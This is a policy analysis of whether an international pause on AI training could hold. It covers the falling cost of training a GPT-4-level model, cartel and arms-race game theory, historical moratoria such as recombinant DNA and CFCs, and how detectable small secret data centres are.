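Small developers also may not get the full benefit of algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Both help more as training runs get larger. A modern transformer needed about a sixth of the compute of an older design at 10^15 FLOP and about a 26th at 3 ×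 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolating the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold, but that is far beyond the range of the experiments, which stopped at 10^18 FLOP.

If that finding holds, a halt would slow algorithmic progress somewhat by capping the size of training runs. A newcomer could still scale up to the cap and benefit from existing algorithmic gains as it did so.

Better data may explain much of the rest. Ho points out that a tenfold annual improvement implies a million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, and that their designs do not look different enough to account for it. Developers now filter their training text heavily and generate some of it with other models. Ho thinks data and scale both matter, but isn't sure that together they fully explain the measured rates.

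*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of using a model to reach a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, it estimates that better algorithms account for about a threefold fall each year. These figures are for running models, not training them, so they are better evidence of rapid progress in general than of any particular rate for training.

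### Training a GPT-4-level model in December 2026

Suppose a newcomer wants to train a model as capable as the original GPT-4, three and three-quarter years after its release. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the compute needed fell by a factor of three each year, it has fallen by a factor of 3^3.75, or about 62, to 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the run would take about 240,000 H100-hours. At $2 an hour, that is a little under half a million dollars.

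The table repeats the sum for other rates, and also at $2.74 an hour.

| Fall in compute per year | FLOP needed | H100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 × 10^25 | 14.6 million | $29 million | $40 million |
| 3-fold | 3.4 × 10^23 | 240,000 | $470,000 | $650,000 |
| 6-fold | 2.5 × 10^22 | 18,000 | $35,000 | $48,000 |
| 10-fold | 3.7 × 10^21 | 2,600 | $5,200 | $7,100 |
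| 60-fold | 4.5 × 10^18 | 3 | $6 | $9 |

Nobody can train a GPT-4-level model in three hours on one chip, so the 60-fold rate cannot have held for the whole period. A threefold rate may be too slow, at least for benchmark scores. Four of MIRI's trend lines begin in March 2023, presumably with GPT-4 itself, and the slowest falls 8.6-fold a year until July 2025. At that rate, the compute requirement would have been about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP by then, lower than the table's threefold figure for December 2026. But a small model that matches GPT-4's test scores may know much less and be less useful for other work, so training a real equivalent would probably take more compute.

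Renting an H100 now costs more than two dollars an hour. The price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts completed rentals at $2.74 in mid-October 2026 and the median advertised price at $3.53. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent in October than in January, as Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* notes. Over the long run, the computing a dollar buys has grown about 1.3-fold a year, according to a figure cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The shortage reversed that trend for renters, but even a 35% rise in rents affects the cost of entry much less than a threefold fall in the compute required.

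Finding the chips may be harder than paying for them. At the threefold rate, a GPT-4-level run would keep 64 H100s busy for about five months. SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that half the providers it asked for 64 chips had sold out. By December the market for smaller orders had eased. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* quotes Musk as saying that prices were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips but rising significantly for large blocks with fast networking. The falling prices apply to a GPT-4-level run, which now needs only a small block, but not to a frontier run, which needs a large one.

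These costs depend on an estimate of GPT-4's training compute, which OpenAI has not published. If the true figure were twice the estimate, every cost in the table would double. A less experienced team would also get less computation out of its chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that two Chinese companies ran their chips at 15 to 35% of top speed. At 15%, the cost rises to about $1.7 million.

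The biggest omission is the computing done before the final run. Developers spend most of their research computing on experiments, failed attempts, generated data and models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax in roughly the following year. In the same proportions, a newcomer whose final run cost $650,000 would spend about $3 million to $7 million on computing in total.

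It would also have to pay its staff. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, and junior researchers at DeepSeek between $100,000 and $200,000, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Twenty people at these salaries would cost $2 million to $7 million for a year. So a realistic budget might be $5 million to $14 million, plus whatever the data costs. That is about 8 to 22 times the price of the final run, but still within reach of thousands of companies and many universities and wealthy individuals.

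### The rising price of the frontier

By contrast, the cost of training a frontier model has risen. For the ten largest models at any time, the hardware and energy cost of the final training run grew about 2.4-fold a year from 2016. Growth has since been a little slower. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to show that, by July 2026, the most expensive run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, which is about a doubling every year. The most expensive run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI calculated that the largest runs would pass a billion dollars by 2027 if the 2.4-fold annual growth continued.

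Costs at the frontier rise because developers use better methods to build more capable models rather than to spend less. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year, while the total capacity of newly sold AI chips grows 2.5-fold. The largest runs therefore need a growing share of the new chips. An Epoch AI analyst told Transformer in 2025 that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. If each chip costs $2.74 an hour and runs at 40% of its top speed, such a run would cost about $1.9 billion.

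The final training run is only part of the cost. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That includes the cost of serving customers, which a newcomer with no customers would avoid, but matching Anthropic's research would still take billions of dollars a year.

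Analysts disagree about how far better methods can make up for less computing power. Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably could not close the gap. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* says the company competes with Anthropic and OpenAI using "far, far fewer resources". Ten weeks before the release, Amodei had said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Kimi K3's failure on Surge AI's tax tasks suggests that it had not caught up in everything, but the model still shows that the rising cost of frontier runs does little to keep out a well-organised follower.

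The two trends have opposite effects on a pause. If governments set the limit near the frontier, only a few companies will be able to afford to break it, and their number may hardly grow for some years. More companies could afford to break a limit set at GPT-4's capability, because the cost of doing so has already fallen from tens of millions of dollars to a few million.

### Researchers and what they know

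Scher and colleagues guessed that perhaps only hundreds of people are critical to frontier research. If so, talent would be a tighter constraint than chips. The evidence for such a small number is indirect. Companies spend heavily on researchers, which they would be unlikely to do if they could easily replace them. Leading companies pay very large sums to hire individual researchers from one another, and even junior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs. An earlier Epoch AI study found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49% of the cost of developing several leading models.

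Past breakthroughs are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. OpenAI and Google developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws (which predict how models improve with more compute) and reasoning models. Both had excellent researchers, but they also had more chips than almost anyone else, and experiments use most of a laboratory's computing power. It is hard to say whether the researchers or the chips mattered more. "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy," Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer. xAI's experience also suggests that money can't fully replace good methods. Grok 4 had more pre-training than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

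It takes much less talent to repeat a breakthrough than to make one. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. A newcomer that wants to reach an old capability needs people who can repeat a breakthrough, and there are many more of them than people who can make one.

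Know-how used to spread through published papers. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training data in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4. By late 2023, Pilz and colleagues thought that efficiency improvements spread mainly through employees who changed companies. One experienced researcher can save a new employer months of failed experiments by saying which ideas did not work. A follower that learns this way should need less exploration and so spend a larger share of its money on final training runs. MiniMax's relatively high share fits this pattern, but Z.ai's does not, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% when its video models are excluded.

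Leading companies also learn from followers by reading their papers and hiring their staff. This is one reason Epoch AI doubts that copying can close a tenfold gap in computing power at the frontier. The objection would be much weaker during a halt, because the leaders could not use what they learned to train better models. They might also dismiss researchers they no longer needed, which would spread the leaders' knowledge faster.

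AI that can do research will lower this barrier further, but leading companies benefit first. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI expects this kind of AI help to widen the leaders' advantage, because they can run more copies of the best models and keep the strongest for themselves.

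During a halt on training, everyone could still use the models already on sale, so a newcomer could rent some of the expertise it would otherwise have to hire. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that automated research could quickly reduce the compute needed for a given capability. However, research assistants of any kind need chips for their experiments, and a million of them may struggle to divide up the work. Still, if a regulator is counting on a shortage of talent to keep newcomers out, the halted companies' own products help remove that barrier.

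### What entrants gain from other developers' models

Newcomers can also build on existing models through distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, which gives them some of that model's abilities without the cost of the research behind them. DistilBERT, an example from 2019, kept 97% of its teacher model's performance and took about 3% of the compute. Gains for today's general-purpose models are harder to measure. Epoch AI thinks distillation could cut the compute needed severalfold, and by more for narrow skills, but probably not tenfold across all skills.

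Distillation has limits. Very small models cannot hold all of a large model's knowledge, and distilled models often do better on benchmarks than in general use. A follower must also still do much of its own reasoning training. Despite Kratsios's accusation against Moonshot, Interconnects argues that distillation contributed relatively little to Kimi K3 and credits the company's work on data, algorithms and design. If that is right, companies cannot shut out a competitor like Moonshot by guarding their models' answers more closely.

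An open-weight release lets an entrant adapt a finished model for its own purposes at a small fraction of the original cost. The entrant can also study the design and use the model to prepare data for a new one. Open weights may even reduce the number of organisations that train large models without reducing the number that could, since a company that can download a good model has less reason to build its own. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that, for routine work, cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less than frontier ones.

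Future releases of open-weight models depend on a few companies' choices. Baidu began publishing its models' weights after DeepSeek's success, while Meta and Alibaba have both moved towards keeping theirs closed. Weights that have already been published cannot be recalled, and several open-weight models already outperform the original GPT-4. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, models that run on a single consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within about a year. Someone who wants GPT-4's abilities therefore does not need even the few million dollars that a new training project would cost. They can download a model and run it at home, which a halt on training would not prevent.

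## How the number of participants affects whether restraint holds

As training gets cheaper, more organisations become able to break a pause. How much each one weakens the pause depends on why members keep to an agreement. Economists have studied this question mostly through cartels, which are groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. A cartel member could earn more for a while by undercutting the others, much as a developer might gain by training while its rivals pause.

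### A price agreement among n firms

The standard calculation appears in a report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*. Suppose n identical firms agree on a high price that earns them a total profit of π in each period, so that each firm gets π/n. A firm values a pound of next period's profit at δ pounds today, where δ is between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient firms. A firm that always keeps the agreement earns a stream of profits worth

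(π/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π / (n(1 − δ))

A firm that charges slightly less than the others takes the whole market and earns π, but only once. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again. Keeping the agreement pays if π / (n(1 − δ)) is at least π, which means

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two firms can therefore keep an agreement if each values next period's profit at least half as much as today's. With five firms the minimum is 80%, and with twelve it is 92%. It rises because each firm in a larger group has a smaller share to lose and more rivals to take business from.

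A cruder calculation leaves out incentives. If each member independently complies with probability 0.95, all n members comply with probability 0.95^n. The table shows the results of both calculations.

| Members | Lowest δ that sustains the agreement | Chance that all comply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.21 |

The 95% figure is only an illustration, and small changes to it have a large effect. Twelve developers that each complied with 98.7% probability would be as reliable as three at 95%. In practice, developers' decisions to comply are also not independent, because a developer that suspects a rival of cheating has more reason to cheat.

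A period is the time the other firms need to notice a breach and respond, so faster detection makes the thresholds for δ easier to meet and can make up for a larger membership. At an interest rate of 10% a year, an agreement can hold with at most 11 firms if they need a year to notice cheating and respond, and with up to 126 if they need a month.

But members also have to recognise cheating. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a market where a firm that loses its sales cannot tell whether a rival undercut it or demand collapsed. The firms then have to start price wars even when demand was the cause, since otherwise cheaters would always blame demand. Developers would face a similar difficulty if a rival's model suddenly improved, because the improvement might come from a forbidden training run or from better post-training.

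Inequality among members can matter as much as their number. A firm with a share s of the market needs a discount factor δ of at least 1 − s to keep to the agreement, so a firm with 5% needs 0.95, the same as each firm in a cartel of twenty equal firms. An agreement among five developers could be as fragile as that cartel if one of them were far behind. The leader may also be hard to keep in the agreement, since a firm with lower costs or a better product has less to fear from retaliation.

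The pricing game exaggerates the effect of the number of participants in one respect. Cartel members divide a fixed profit, so every newcomer reduces everyone else's share, but each developer would get the full benefit of a lower risk of catastrophe however many there are. A developer that pauses to reduce that risk would therefore lose as much if the agreement collapsed in a group of thirty as in a group of three, although it might have more rivals to overtake by cheating.

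### When one breach could decide the race

Fear of retaliation keeps the members of a cartel honest, and it works only if the game goes on. Ivaldi and colleagues consider a market of two firms in which, in each period, there is a probability ρ that somebody makes an invention so drastic that it drives the others out. The same reasoning for n firms gives

δ ≥ (1 − 1/n) / (1 − ρ)

Because δ is always below 1, the agreement cannot hold once ρ, the chance per period that someone suddenly wins, reaches 1/n, however patient the firms are. That threshold is 50% for two firms, 20% for five and about 8% for twelve, so a small group can tolerate a much greater chance of a sudden win.

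Restraint may be even harder to sustain in AI, because a developer that breaks a pause is working on the invention itself, whereas undercutting a rival's price in this model does not make the invention more likely. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this as a game between two governments, each of which chooses whether to pause or secretly advance. If one government breaks out before the other finds out and responds, the game ends and nobody can punish it afterwards, so the outcome depends on detecting a breach in time. In the game, neither government will accept verification whose burden exceeds what that government gains by cooperating instead of racing.

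The argument depends on whether AI offers a prize that can be won only once. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) accepts that the first developer of advanced AI might gain control of entire markets or a decisive strategic advantage, but adds that this may prove wrong if several developers get there at nearly the same time, or if espionage and independent discovery spread the technology. Leads at the frontier have shrunk to a few months since GPT-4, so breaking a pause in that period would probably have given a developer only a temporary lead, which rivals could respond to. However, past leads are weak evidence about AI that can improve itself.

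### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race for a single prize. Each of n teams wants to build the first powerful AI and decides how much safety to give up for speed. The model doesn't include an agreement that teams could keep or break.

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to a rival, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If μ is large, capability affects who wins more than reducing safety does.

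When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1 (full safety), where e is the level of enmity and n is the number of teams. Below that maximum, doubling the number of teams halves the winner's safety. The table uses the paper's formulas to compare the chance of disaster with two and five teams, at maximum enmity (e = 1) and with μ = 2.

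| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but extra teams make a disaster less likely when capability matters enough and each team knows only its own. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

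A more surprising result is that teams take more risks when they know how close their rivals are, so knowledge of capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Inspectors enforcing a pause might therefore do better to report only whether each developer has kept to the limit, without revealing its capabilities. However, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

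The same paper cites a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which dividing a fixed total of industry resources among more firms shifts effort towards speed. Most other recent models have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges this as a limitation, since private companies and smaller states may also be in the race.

Two-player models help show whether racing is inevitable. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race only if the other races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable, and each side mainly needs assurance that the other will hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026)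 adds a measure of how much better it is to win a safe race than to lose one. If the difference is small, neither side has much reason to accept the danger of racing.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can each choose any speed from a complete pause to a full race. When neither firm is ahead, both can pause if their models are only slightly beyond what safety research can handle. If their models are far beyond it, both race. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all favour restraint, but racing is still possible even when safety research moves almost as fast as development at full speed.

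*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a simpler game, in which two companies choose between safe progress and faster, unsafe progress that may cost the eventual winner everything. If each must pick one approach for the whole race, restraint depends on the risk of such a loss for a company that always plays unsafe. Both play unsafe when that risk is below 51.5%, and both play safe when it is above 92.1%. Between those levels, they may settle on either approach.

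With two companies, most of a safe company's expected reward is its half of a prize of 100. If five companies shared the prize and nothing else changed, the risk needed to make safe play stable would rise from 51.5% to about 76%. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies, but it also changes the payments in each round, so the 76% is only a rough guide.

### The most optimistic member

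Agreements can also fail when no one is greedy or hostile. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Each member can take some action alone, and each estimates its value independently and imperfectly. If the action is harmful, someone may still overestimate its value enough to take it, and this becomes more likely as the group grows.

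If each of N people independently has probability p of wrongly judging an action worthwhile, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. "The Unilateralist's Curse" gives an example in which the action's true value is −1 and the errors in people's estimates of that value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, which makes p about 16%. The chance that somebody acts is then 29% for two people, about 50% for four and 87% for twelve. During a pause, the action could be training a larger model, and the developer most confident in its own safety methods would be the one to break the agreement.

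People who understand this problem can correct for it by demanding stronger evidence before they act alone. In another of the paper's examples, someone in a group of two should act only if they estimate the value to be above 0.54, and someone in a group of four only if they estimate it to be above 1. Developers could also pool their evidence or accept a common auditor's decision. The developers' errors are probably not independent, since they read much of the same research, and shared errors make twelve developers behave more like a smaller group.

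The curse also affects agreements that need everyone's consent. If each developer will pause only when all the others do, a single developer that underestimates the benefits of pausing can prevent it. Several company heads offered to pause on this condition in 2026, and each additional developer they insist on including is another that might refuse.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who act without general approval often do good, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues admit history does not clearly support their advice to conform. The objection matters here because the curse is harmful only if the unilateral action is harmful. Someone who thinks a pause is a mistake would welcome a developer breaking it.

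### Laboratory markets and real cartels

Experimenters have tested the effect of numbers by paying students to run imaginary firms. In the best-known study, *Two are few and four are many* (2004) by Huck, Normann and Oechssler, firms repeatedly chose how much to produce without being able to talk to each other. Pairs sometimes held back output to keep prices up, but groups of four or five did not. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth later gave firms 1,200 periods to learn to cooperate. Pairs gradually learned to, but no group of four cooperated permanently.

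This result changes when participants can talk to each other. In *Explicit vs. tacit collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012), 168 students set prices between 0 and 100 in markets of two, four, six or eight firms. The firm with the lowest price made all the sales. In one part of the experiment the firms could not communicate. In the other they could exchange typed messages for a minute before each round, but their promises were not binding.

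| Firms | Average selling price without talking | With talking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Eight firms that could talk did slightly better than two that could not. The benefit of talking also lasted, as groups of four that had talked in the first part of the experiment kept prices at an average of 67 after the experimenters cut off communication. *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) reports a later experiment in which firms chose quantities. Pairs again cooperated more easily than larger groups when firms could not talk, but the number of firms made no significant difference when they could.

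"Four are many" is too pessimistic a guide for developers discussing a pause, because they can talk to each other, but the kind of talk matters. *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* finds that non-binding public announcements help firms collude only when there are two firms and they are alike. AI executives' statements in interviews and essays are more like such announcements than like a negotiation.

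These experiments have limits. The students stood to earn about £14, everyone saw every price after each round, and a cheater could never win for good. Real cartels have more at stake, and the evidence on how size affects their survival is mixed. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed many studies and found that cartels last about five years on average, though many collapse within a year and some survive for decades. In one set of American cases, 52% of cartels with ten or fewer members lasted at least six years, compared with 64% of larger ones. But other studies found that cartels lasted longer in industries with fewer large firms.

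The number of participants may still matter, because researchers mostly see the cartels that authorities caught, and two or three firms may be able to keep prices high without forming a cartel. A trade association or a government also played a key role in organising every modern international cartel with more than about six members. Members of successful cartels monitored one another through sales reports or a joint sales agency instead of relying on price wars.

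Cartels failed most often because new firms entered the market or because members could not agree on how to adapt to changing conditions. Cheating was a less common cause. If a pause is similar, developers outside it may be a greater danger than secret cheating by those inside. Some evidence also suggests that patience matters. Levenstein and Suslow's *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, a study of more than 500 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, found that cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high.

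### The recombinant DNA moratorium

The halt that the Future of Life Institute cited as a precedent began in July 1974, when a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would splice in DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. The group could not punish anyone who refused. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where about 140 people agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules.

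The small number of participants probably helped. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, their leaders knew one another, and a scientist who published a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach. But the moratorium also lasted only about seven months and left most of the field's work unrestricted. Most of the scientists depended on public grants rather than sales.

Those conditions soon changed. Herbert Boyer, one of the technique's inventors, co-founded the company Genentech in April 1976. In June, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines that bound only the institutions it funded. Other federal agencies adopted them for their own research, but Congress passed none of the bills that would have covered private companies. Companies generally said they would comply, and in 1980 the NIH set up a voluntary scheme for them to register their work.

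Commercial and scientific rivalry led to a breach in a university laboratory bound by the National Institutes of Health's guidelines on recombinant DNA. In early 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing a Harvard group to clone the insulin gene and used a carrier molecule that the institutes had not yet certified. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the public learned of the breach only months later. Very few groups were in the race, so a small number of competitors did not guarantee restraint when the prize was valuable.

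Cambridge, Massachusetts, addressed the gap in the federal rules in 1977 by passing an ordinance that applied to both universities and companies. Berg later warned that scientists should agree on rules early, because it would be too late once corporate researchers dominated a field. By that standard, it was already late to agree on rules for frontier AI in 2023, because companies dominated the field.

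### The phase-out of CFCs

The ban on chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, applied to companies that were already making money from them. Manufacturers were using them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam when scientists found that they were destroying the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their production and use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required a full phase-out by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in the rest. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

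Few companies made CFCs, and the American firm DuPont accounted for about a quarter of world production. Governments could therefore restrict supply at a few factories instead of regulating the many thousands of businesses that used the chemicals. Scher and colleagues would apply the same idea to AI by monitoring chip factories and data centres.

Several other things made the treaty work. The large producers were developing substitutes, which they could sell at higher prices once the old chemicals were gone. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a fund paid the costs of poorer countries that joined. Damage to the ozone layer was measurable, and it came from the total amount released over many years, so one violator could not cause a sudden disaster. Under a halt on AI training, companies would have no comparable substitute to sell. They could keep selling their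 existing models, but they would have nothing to offer customers who wanted a more capable one.

Even this treaty was breached. Smugglers brought large quantities of CFCs into the United States in the 1990s. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government took action, and emissions fell. The ozone layer could survive the roughly six years it took to notice the problem, but a GPT-4-sized training run takes about three months, so a developer could finish one long before a similar delay was over.

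### What a state's penalties change

Members of a cartel have to punish one another, because no court will enforce their agreement. A state can punish a breach itself. Suppose it catches a cheating firm with probability q and imposes a fine F. Even a firm that cares nothing about the future will then keep the agreement if

qF ≥ π × (1 − 1/n)

To deter a firm from cheating, the expected fine must be at least half of what it would gain if there are two firms, and 92% if there are twelve, but it never has to exceed the whole gain. An expected fine equal to the gain makes compliance the better choice for every firm, however many there are. A state that catches only half of all breaches can compensate by doubling the fine.

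A state can also stop a breach before it succeeds. Suppose each of thirty developers has a 5% chance of trying to break a pause, and a regulator stops nine attempts in ten. The chance that nobody succeeds is 0.995^30, or 86%. With three such developers and no regulator, the chance is also about 86% (0.95^3).

The number of developers still matters under such a law, because with more of them inspectors have more sites to visit and more newcomers to find. Fines also won't deter every company. A company that expects its next model to be worth trillions of dollars may treat any realistic fine as a cost of doing business, and one that sincerely believes the model would save lives may pay it willingly. The state would have to be able to halt the training run to stop either company.

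All this assumes that some authority can enforce a pause on the participants. The United States and China have no such authority over them, so they would have to rely on each other's restraint, as two firms in a cartel do. In almost all of these models, restraint is most likely to hold with two participants, but if one breach could decide the race, neither government could count on a later chance to retaliate.

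## How small a training project can be and still be found

Two governments that cannot punish each other may still keep to a pause if each expects to learn of a secret training run before it finishes. The chance of detection depends on the size of the data centre, because small ones look like other buildings and are easier to miss. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and asked how small a facility could get before each kind of measure stopped working. They concluded that the search for hidden chips would fail first, somewhere below 10,000 H100-equivalents. About 6,400 H100s could repeat GPT-4's training run in three months.

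### Three tasks, and where each one fails

The first task is to stop monitored chips from being used to break the rules. Inspectors can watch a data centre with tamper-proof cameras, measure its power use and network traffic, and rerun parts of a declared training run to check that the results match. If doubts remain, they can have the chips switched off. A lower limit on training compute makes inspection more expensive because it brings more organisations under the rules. But inspection can work at any limit, because inspectors watch each chip separately.

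Governments must also track new chips from the factory to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, they could halt chip production altogether, because so few companies supply the essential parts. A much lower limit might make it worthwhile to build a secret factory for simpler chips. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied, so governments would become unable to find secret data centres before they became unable to find secret factories.

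Finally, governments must find existing chips that nobody has declared. If they track new chips successfully, they need to do this only when the agreement begins, since no more chips can reach hidden sites afterwards. If they fail, the system "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show".

The paper defines a measure's enforcement breaking point as the compute limit at which the measure stops working. It finds no clear breaking point for the first two tasks, partly because it assumes inspectors have physical access to every monitored chip and leaves aside legal, commercial and political obstacles. The third task does have one, but the eight proposals cover that task less than they cover supervising known data centres. Progress on detection may be harder, so Koopmanschap and Barten don't conclude that researchers should concentrate on it.

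### What a satellite can recognise

AI chips turn electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it makes a data centre easier to detect. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them looks odd from above. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

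Electricity records also become less useful as projects get smaller. A power company can see a steady load of 10 MW, though paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which the researchers who made it thought was probably too low. Inspectors could plausibly visit them all. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, the power used by a 100-chip facility, and millions of other businesses use about as much.

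The 10 MW limit comes from a single test. Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres, and it identified every one above 10 MW in his sample. It missed all four below that size, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. The sample apparently contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this one analysis shows detection is possible at 10 MW but does not establish the smallest detectable size. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Deliberate concealment could also keep larger sites from being found, and they cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

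Recognising a data centre in a photograph is also easier than finding one in a whole country. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. It describes satellite images as well suited to following construction but poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. Its best example of overhead images exposing a breach involves a site that was already known, xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis. In April 2025, photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines there, though the company had been offered permits for 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after complaints.

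Images cannot show what the chips inside a building are doing. A halt that covers only training would still let data centres run existing models, so inspectors have to go inside the sites they find to check for training.

Spies, whistleblowers, leaks and official interviews can reveal training projects that satellites miss. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates these methods as highly feasible and usable within a year. But they also work less well for small projects, which employ fewer people who might talk.

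The computing power that fits below the limit is growing, because AI chips' performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year, according to the same report. If satellites continued to miss sites below 10 MW, the most powerful site they could miss would have about ten times as much computing power after five years. A halt would have to cover chip design as well as training to prevent this.

### How many chips are unaccounted for

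Inspectors can also use sales records to trace where chips went. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, which estimated the world's stock at 20.2 million AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to particular companies. These figures seem to count H100-equivalents rather than individual chips, since Epoch AI describes Google's 5 million H100-equivalents as roughly a quarter of the total. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to Chinese companies not named in the data, and the rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

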